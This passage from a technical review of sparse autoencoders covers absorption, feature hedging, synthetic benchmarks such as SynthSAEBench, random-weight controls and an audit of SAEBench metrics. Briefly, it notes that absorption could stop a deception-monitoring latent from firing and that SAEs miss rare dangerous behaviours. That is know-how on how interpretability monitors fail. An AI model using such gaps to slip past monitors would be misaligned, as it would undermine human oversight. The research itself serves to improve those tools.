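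From this network they calculated the weights of an SAE directly, without training one. They took the true features to be pairs of a word and a position, such as "actor as subject", which makes 159 in total. They scored each SAE by how likely a feature's latent was to be more active on a sentence with that feature than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the calculated SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and with one trained on labels for the 159 pairs:

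| Model | TopK | Trained with labels | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

The comparison with TopK is uneven, because calculating the SAE also required knowing each word and its role. But the result shows that the 159 latents needn't be unrelated facts about the model, since they can all come from 82 words and three roles. The network also worked on some pairs that the researchers had left out of its training. "Actor" would then span a plane, with one direction for the actor as subject and another for the actor as object. However, all the sentences had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand. Ordinary text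 has far more varied grammar, and it is less clear what the roles would be.

### How much of the linear view survives

Engels and colleagues separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. One is that every feature lies along a single line, and the other is that an activation is a sum of a few features. They reject only the first. Their version is

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where each p is a point in one feature's own low-dimensional space, and most are zero on any given token. If every such space has one dimension, this is the original hypothesis. They still call the circle of days linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. This definition also covers the character counts and the pairs of words and roles. It only says something about a model if the spaces are small, because any set of activations fits in a space with enough dimensions.

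Single directions can also describe a curve well near any one point. Gurnee and colleagues closely reconstructed the averages for all 150 counts from their ten latents, and they first noticed the curve because they had seen those latents in the model's computation. They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler, but it took a lot of work to find, and finding one may not be possible for a concept that nobody knows how to measure.

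### What changes for each view of true features

If some features are not single directions, the hidden-directions view would have to change the most. Its list of directions would become a list of low-dimensional spaces, some containing a curve or a set of points. The strong feature hypothesis would be false as stated. Comparing SAEs direction by direction could also mislead. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with latents pointing right, up, left and down, while another uses the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but their MCC is only 0.71.

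Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents, but it probably can't explain the most extreme cases. If two SAEs each cover a plane with four evenly spaced latents, every latent in one has a partner in the other with a similarity of at least 0.71. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for US Supreme Court citations that had no partner above 0.10. A feature would need many more dimensions than a circle to produce a mismatch that large.

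If true features are defined as units of computation, their number of dimensions matters less than which changes affect the rest of the network. This definition favours treating the character count as one multi-dimensional feature, since attention heads rotate the whole curve, and the days of the week as perhaps seven features. But ablating one latent at a time is then a poor test, because neighbouring latents on a curve may carry much of the same information.

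The view that features are whatever units are useful needs little revision, because the useful unit can depend on the task. A latent for Tuesday is enough to find texts about Tuesdays, but someone explaining how Claude breaks lines will want the curve that represents the number of characters in the current line.

Benchmark results depend on which feature shapes the designers allow. A test that scores only the single best latent for "year" would fail an SAE that represents years accurately with 20 latents, but RAVEL and MIB might pass it. In SynthSAEBench, every true feature is a single direction because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data that way. They call it a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real model. An SAE that passes could still split curved features into pieces, since the synthetic data contains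 none.

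## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features when the answer is known

An SAE can miss the true features even when each one is a single direction. Researchers can test this by building activations from directions they chose, or by studying a network on a task simple enough that they know roughly what it should represent. The Conjecture group took the first approach in 2022, and its SAEs recovered nearly all the features. Later experiments used data in which some features imply others or are very rare, and most SAEs did much worse.

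### Why the loss can favour a merged latent

Till offered an early explanation of how an SAE could fail to recover the true features in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* Suppose a layer has three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one latent for each feature, but Till argued that it may instead learn the first two features and their sum, and ignore the rare one.

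The loss function shows when this happens. Let the three directions be at right angles, let each feature have strength 1 when it is present, and let λ be 0.2. If a latent points straight at something of length a and fires with strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. The best choice of f is a − λ/2, which gives

loss = λa − λ²/4

One feature alone gives a loss of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, so two features with separate latents give a loss of 0.38. Their sum has length √2, or about 1.41, so a single latent pointing at the sum gives a loss of only 0.273. A feature with no latent adds its squared length, 1, to the error.

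| Features present | Loss with the three true features | Loss with feature 1, feature 2 and their sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone or 2 alone | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 together | 0.38 | 0.273 |
| 3 alone | 0.19 | 1 |

The merged latent lowers the loss by 0.107 each time features 1 and 2 occur together. If that happens in 10% of activations, the average reduction is 0.0107. Ignoring feature 3 raises the loss by 0.81 each time it appears. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss if feature 3 appears in fewer than about 1.3% of activations, and most features in a language model are probably rarer than that.

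For this to work, the latents for features 1 and 2 must stay off when both features are present. One reader asked Till whether an encoder could do this, and another replied with suitable weights. In this example, latent 1 can take the strength of feature 1, subtract the strength of feature 2 and multiply the result by 0.9. This gives 0.9 when only feature 1 is present and zero when both are.

Lowering λ to 0.02 helps, because the SAE then leaves out feature 3 only if it appears in fewer than about 0.12% of activations, but a smaller λ also encourages sparsity less. A fourth latent would leave room for feature 3, but the merged latent would still be in the dictionary, and nothing would mark it as a mixture. If the strengths of features 1 and 2 vary, the SAE may instead use the fourth latent for a second mixture of them in different proportions.

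Till proposed adding a penalty for latents that point in similar directions. When a reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0, but that score doesn't measure whether the latents became more accurate. Another reader found that each direction in a GPT-2 SAE was much closer to its nearest neighbour than random directions would be. Either merged latents with shared parts or true features that come in clusters would cause this.

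### Absorption

In Till's example, the SAE has to give up a rare feature to gain a merged latent. When one feature implies another, the SAE can merge them without giving anything up. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption*, using four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

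The group then changed the data so that one of the rare features appeared only when the common one did. The common feature's latent still had the right direction, but it no longer fired when the rare feature was present. The rare feature's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still correct.

By the arithmetic above, this cuts the loss from 0.38 to 0.273 whenever both features are present, without dropping any other feature. Even a tiny sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption, and Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. More data or longer training won't prevent absorption, because the solution with absorption has a lower loss than the true one.

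Comparing directions would hardly reveal that the common feature's latent misses a fifth of the cases it should fire on. Three of the four latents match a true feature exactly and the fourth has a similarity of 0.71, so the MCC is about 0.93.

To look for absorption in a real model, the group used spelling, since anyone can check which letter a word starts with. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word. They then looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In this test, the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but stayed off for the word "short", although the model can spell it.

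The latent for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it changed the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's before ablating it. This is good evidence that the "short" latent represented the first letter in place of the main latent.

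"A is for Absorption" counted a case as absorption only if the probe recognised the letter, all the main latents stayed off, and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. This probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes words where several other latents together encode the letter or the main latent still fires weakly. Even so, the paper found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

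The same thing could happen to a latent used to monitor a model for deception, where it would matter more than it does with first letters. If one kind of deception is common enough to have its own latent, the general deception latent may not activate in those cases.

### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse. An SAE with too few latents can also learn mixtures of features without any sparsity penalty, because mixing them reduces reconstruction error. Suppose a feature for rain is present in 20% of activations, and a feature for umbrellas is present in half of those and nowhere else. Their directions are orthogonal, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points at "rain", the average squared error is 0.09, assuming the best possible offset. If it tilts 33 degrees towards "umbrella", the error falls to about 0.04, because the latent captures part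 of the umbrella feature while reconstructing rain only slightly less accurately.

If umbrellas were just as common but had nothing to do with rain, tilting the latent wouldn't help. The problem occurs only when features are correlated and the SAE is narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named it "feature hedging" in a 2025 paper. In later experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on artificial data, stronger correlations raised the explained variance of most SAEs and slightly lowered the accuracy of their latents, as we would expect if the latents were mixing correlated features.

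A second latent would remove the need to hedge in the rain example. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, so widening an SAE can replace one kind of mixture with another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE also learns incorrect features if its L0 is incorrect. For example, an SAE might have two latents for the rain data but be allowed to activate only one at a time. If the latents match the true features, "rain" and "umbrella", the SAE must leave out the umbrella whenever both are present, but it makes no errors if they represent "rain" and "rain plus umbrella". So a TopK SAE can learn an absorbed latent just because k is too small, even though it has no sparsity penalty.

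Suppose two features never occur together, so the true L0 is 1 whenever either is present, but the SAE can use two latents at once. If the two latents tilt slightly away from each other, they can still reconstruct every activation perfectly by firing together. The true directions are then one of many pairs that reconstruct the activations equally well, whereas they would be the only such pair if the SAE could use just one latent at a time.

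Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, so the right L0 is also unknown. In the first-letter experiment, latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed few words but often fired on the wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against calling these values optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter.

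### SynthSAEBench

Most of these experiments used only a few features. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, combines the same difficulties on a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are present at a time. The most common features are present in roughly 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%.

About two-thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees like the one from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever". To make an activation, the program first draws a set of features, with some correlation between them. It then removes any feature whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child of each parent, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Finally, it gives each remaining feature a strength and adds up their directions. On average, a feature's direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour's.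 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have about as much overlap if it held a billion features.

They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They tried L0 values from 15 to 45 and repeated each run with five random seeds. To score an SAE, they matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature.

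No SAE design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, and the highest MCC, although their reconstructions were poor. Logistic regression probes trained on labels had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations did contain the information in a form that a linear classifier could use.

The comparison is a little unfair to the SAEs. The researchers chose the best firing threshold for each probe, but counted a latent as firing whenever its strength was above zero, so even a trace of interference from another feature counted as a mistake. They also tested the probes only on the 4,096 most common features. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, and it would be useful to test the latents with tuned thresholds too.

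The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so they couldn't have found them all, and this shortage strongly encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they think SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They want designs that learn some features cleanly even when there isn't room for the rest. That is a reasonable goal, but the score of 0.88 doesn't show how much of the problem would remain with a wide enough SAE.

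### Better reconstruction from worse directions

The most surprising result in SynthSAEBench concerned matching pursuit SAEs. A matching pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This could have helped in the clock-face example, where an ordinary SAE used only latent 1 for the activation (1.5, 0.87). Subtracting latent 1's contribution leaves (0, 0.87). The second latent now fits best, with a strength of 0.75, and adding it reduces the squared error from 0.75 to 0.19.

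On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions of the five designs, but low F1 and MCC scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 but kept the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the activations worse, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even though their latents moved further from the true features.

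A more powerful encoder seems able to get good reconstructions from bad directions. If the first latent is slightly wrong, the next can correct the error, so training puts less pressure on the first to be right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why simple encoders have been so hard to beat, despite their known limitations.

### Rare features and the exception of TopK

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features present at a time. They trained SAEs with a target L0 of 20 and exactly as many latents as there were features, so the number of latents could not explain any failure to recover them. The features were independent, so there were no hierarchies to cause absorption.

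In one version of the data, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. Only three features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. It makes sense that they missed the rare features, because a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations has almost no influence on the average error. The result is worrying for anyone who wants to use SAEs to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

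The size of the gap between TopK and BatchTopK is odd, because they differ only in whether the number of active latents is fixed for each activation or on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained, at least when all features were equally common.

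The group repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again did best. With k set to 100, its average similarity to the true features was 0.83, against 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking, by contrast, Matryoshka SAEs came first. They hadn't tested plain TopK, and the two groups used different settings and measures of recovery. Still, it would be premature to pick a winner if the ranking of designs can reverse on the same artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to their simplified data, because the advantage didn't appear in their tests on real models.

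### How much an artificial test can prove

These experiments work as lower-bound tests only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make their test harder. Realistic correlations probably would, but the test is already unusually hard in another way.

The compressed-sensing formula, k log(n/k), roughly estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover the features. For Korznikov and colleagues' data, the estimate is about 100, which equals the number of dimensions available. For SynthSAEBench, it is about 210, with 768 available. The earlier estimate for a language model was about 380, with thousands available. Real features, if they exist at all, might therefore be easier to separate than the ones in this test.

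Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly those features are correlated. They also conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs have problems of their own, but the hypothesis could also be wrong, which would give SAEs a second reason to fail on language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well despite poor reconstruction and ordinary probes beating SAE latents. These similarities make it more likely that a design that improves results on the benchmark will also improve them on a language model. They are weaker evidence that a language model's features resemble the artificial ones, because other kinds of data might produce the same patterns. For example, almost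 any detector that fires more readily catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building similar datasets for rival theories of representation and checking which best matches how SAEs behave on language models. A pattern that appeared under only one theory would help distinguish between them.

Like the Conjecture group's early success, a perfect score couldn't show that a language model contains such features.

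### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a compromise between artificial data and ordinary text. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be very difficult without keeping track of the pieces. Linear probes can also read the position of the pieces from the models' activations.

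This gave the researchers a list of things the models should represent, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece, and Othello has 128. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single latent that best detected each fact and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they collected every latent that was at least 95% reliable as a sign of some fact, and used all of these together to work out the position in new games. These were the best scores:

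| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs were picking up something the models had learned. The scores of 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction are about what we would expect if the SAEs had mostly learned pieces of each fact. Suppose three latents each detect a knight on f3, but in a different third of the positions where there is one, perhaps because each also depends on the surrounding pieces. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5, but together the three identify every position with a knight on f3.

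Whether this counts as failure depends on what the models' own features are. Karvonen and colleagues chose the facts, and a chess model might have features for common arrangements of pieces instead of for single squares. Some latents did detect more abstract things, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The probes show that information about each square lies along a single direction in the model, but not that the model uses those directions. Karvonen and colleagues conclude only that the SAEs failed to capture everything in the model's representation of the board. They acknowledge that even this depends partly on their rule for reading the latents.

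### Known variables in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) dealt with this problem by using a task whose computation other researchers had already traced inside a language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Those researchers had shown that the model detects which name is repeated and where it appears, then copies the other one. The relevant variables are the name to predict, the repeated name and the order of the two.

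Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a dictionary for these variables. To find the vector for "the name to predict is John", they averaged the activations from all prompts where this was true and subtracted the overall average. Each activation was roughly the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each variable. To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as it did with activations from a real prompt whose answer was Mary.

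They put SAEs through the same test, swapping one or two latents, but didn't require the latents to match the labelled vectors, so an SAE could succeed with different but equally useful features. SAEs with the original ReLU design, trained on activations from this task, reconstructed what the model needed but were clearly worse than the labelled dictionary at changing one variable at a time. TopK SAEs were about as good as the labelled dictionary, and Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, came close.

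This is one of the better results for SAEs on a real model, but the conditions were favourable. Makelov and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs only on sentences of this form and allowed them three active latents because there were three variables. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know the right number. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the same general stories couldn't match the labelled dictionary even when the researchers swapped eight latents.

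The group also found two ways for SAEs to go wrong that didn't depend on hierarchy or rarity. One attention head used both the name to predict and the repeated name, but the vectors for the name to predict were slightly longer. In the best case, the SAEs had a reasonable latent for 85% of the names to predict and only 10% of the repeated names. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A small difference in length was apparently enough to make the SAEs largely miss a variable that the model used.

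The other problem was with the order of the names, which has only two possible values. The SAEs often split it into ten or more latents that fired on different groups of sentences, with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since the order might not be part of the sparsest description of GPT-2's activations. To see whether such splitting could be a mistake, they made artificial data with two clusters of points. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, even with unlimited training data.

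## Whether benchmark scores track true features

Researchers can use cases with known answers to test benchmarks as well as SAEs. If a benchmark's scores are a reliable guide to which latents are true features, they should drop when a model has learned nothing and rise as an SAE gets closer to features that researchers planted. Researchers have run both kinds of check on the standard measures, and no measure has passed every check.

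### Scores on models that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, standard at the time, found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested so many places that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should use the same kind of control by running their whole method on a system that lacks what they are looking for and seeing whether they "find" it anyway.

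Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training began. In another, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix. A third also had random weights but kept the trained token embeddings.

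A language model described each latent, and the latent's score was how well a judge could use that description to tell passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong tokens marked. SAEs scored about the same on the trained and random versions of the largest model. The gap was wider in small models, which fits the older finding by Bricken and colleagues that latents from a one-layer model were much less interpretable when its weights were random. Reconstruction scores for the trained and random versions were also often similar.

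The scores did fall when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The judge then did little better than guessing. So the latents on random models seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which a model has before any training.

This suggests a simple explanation, which several people gave in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Many latents on random models fire on a single token, and "fires on the word 'nature'" is about the easiest description a judge could receive. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but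 was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs work on random models at all. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, and random layers preserve it. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z is a sparse code, then multiplying by random weights W gives

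Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse code is the same. The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. The group passed artificial data through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it was a sum of planted features. The group doesn't know which explanation matters more in transformers.

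On the hidden-directions view, a latent for "nature" on a random model could be correct, because a random model does represent its tokens as directions. But the scores don't show that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and other tests do detect a difference. SAEs on a chess model with random weights were almost useless for working out the position on the board, and most of the agreement between separately trained SAEs disappeared when GPT-2's weights were random.

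### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder version, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder can learn when to use it.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. Only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.
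- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give accuracy with one latent and with five:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
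| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. One of the Soft-Frozen SAE's latents was for phrases about future events and deadlines. With a Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

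Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but no single baseline does so on every measure. The Soft-Frozen version nearly matches them on reconstruction, interpretability and causal editing. The Frozen Decoder gives the best result for probing with one latent but is far behind on reconstruction and RAVEL. On this layer, the fully frozen JumpReLU SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.6 at best, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs.

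The Soft-Frozen version is also much less random than it sounds. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

d = 0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (new direction)

where the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.64 and 0.36, so training can choose 36% of the squared length freely. If the new part points at a true feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a Soft-Frozen latent has essentially no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, and that is right, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. In the absorption experiments, the latent for "short" carried the information that the word starts with S, even though its similarity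 to the probe for S was only 0.12.

The group also tightened the limit. When each direction had to keep a similarity of 0.95 to its starting point, only about 10% of its squared length was free to change. Explained variance was still 0.69, compared with 0.43 for directions that started the same way but were frozen, so a small amount of learning in each direction evidently improves reconstruction a lot. RAVEL fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and probing with one latent from 0.66 to 0.64. These two measures are therefore poor at detecting how far an SAE's directions have moved, which supports the group's main point.

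On the other layers, part of the apparent parity may come from how RAVEL is scored. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact, which is half of what RAVEL measures. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 50%, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, which leaves little room for a baseline to do worse.

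Across 30 comparisons between fully trained and restricted SAEs, the fully trained one was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing with one latent in 21, and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs of each, the test could easily miss a modest difference, so the other comparisons don't show that the two kinds perform equally well. Full training usually helps, but often so little that a good score reported without a baseline could have come from an SAE with mostly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

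Random latents do well at probing partly because there are so many of them. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents, and some random directions will happen to point roughly the way activations shift when a text is in French or about sport. This match persists on new texts, unlike the salmon's brain activity, which was a fluke of the sample. But it can occur even if the SAE hasn't learned a feature for French or sport.

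### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin asked whether scores go up when an SAE is known to be better. The audit, from May 2026, set five requirements for a measure of SAE quality:

- It should track how well an SAE recovers the true features, where these are known.
- It should rise as training goes on.
- It should give nearly the same score when someone repeats the test on the same SAE.
- It should separate different SAEs by more than its own random variation.
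- It should rank SAEs in the same way under settings that ought to be interchangeable.

Repeatability had been one of the stated aims of SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues wrote that all its measures must be "deterministic and reproducible". To check, Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, two scores have to differ by about 3.9s before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level:

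| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Standard sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With 10 latents removed, the usual setting in the audit, the average TPP score was 0.025, but two SAEs' scores had to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable. One run was therefore hardly enough to distinguish a typical SAE from one that scores zero.

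### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested them during training. Most measures improved, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed only 10.

This seems to contradict *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both measures and found, using the same kind of check, that average scores rose during training. But the SAEs in that paper trained for only about 200 million tokens, and on average reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million. Chanin left out the first 100 million tokens when calculating the trends. Both results could be right if scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

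A decline is also weaker evidence against a measure than Chanin suggests. The requirement makes sense only if longer training brings an SAE closer to the true features, but training only lowers the loss, and absorption lowers the loss too. If longer training makes general latents miss more of their cases, scores on a good measure of separation between concepts should fall. To tell whether the SAE or the measure is at fault, researchers need SAEs whose quality they know independently of the measure.

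### A perfect SAE with a mediocre score

For this part of the audit, Chanin used 35 SAEs of five designs, trained on the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, and wrote artificial versions of three of the tests. In sparse probing, for example, the task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin could not adapt the other measures, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. Chanin also built an oracle, an SAE whose 4,096 latents have exactly the right directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features.

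Sparse probing did best. With 16 latents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the MCC for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the SAEs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. But for single features, nearly every SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So sparse probing can help to identify a bad SAE, but it can hardly distinguish a good one from a perfect one.

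The correlation also depends on the kind of recovery. Chanin counted a measure as successful if it tracked either the MCC, which scores directions, or the F1, which scores firing. For single features with 16 latents, sparse probing had a correlation of −0.22 with the F1. A probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise latents that fire weakly when they shouldn't. Those weak firings would matter to someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm.

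TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of about zero with the MCC. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, in a control that used features too rare for the SAEs to have room to represent, where a good measure should have shown no correlation.

SCR had a correlation of 0.65 among the trained SAEs when it removed 10 latents, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35. When it removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs generally scored worse. One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. The oracle has a single latent for an unwanted feature, so if the test removes ten, the other nine may contain information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents would lose less of that information. If this is the reason, SCR partly rewards SAEs for splitting features into as many latents as the test removes.

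SCR was also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In a comparison that included the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs, its correlation with the MCC dropped from 0.79 to 0.54 when Chanin trained the test's classifiers on batches of 64 examples instead of 16. Across three variants of the artificial data, with only five trained SAEs each, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

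### Telling similar SAEs apart

To test whether the benchmarks can detect the small improvements claimed for most new designs, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. For each measure, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the variant rather than from the seed or the point in training when the SAE was tested.

Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants. Four of these were reconstruction error, explained variance, the similarity between activations and their reconstructions, and the share of latents that ever fire, none of which measures whether the latents match true features. The other three were RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing on 113 datasets. The average rank correlation between measures was only 0.08 for the variants, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs. Even within the standard sparse-probing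 test, the rankings with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

The four variants may have been about equally good, in which case a working measure should not have separated them. The result matters more for published claims that a small design change raised a score. If such a claim is based on one SAE of each kind, the improvement may well come from the random seed.

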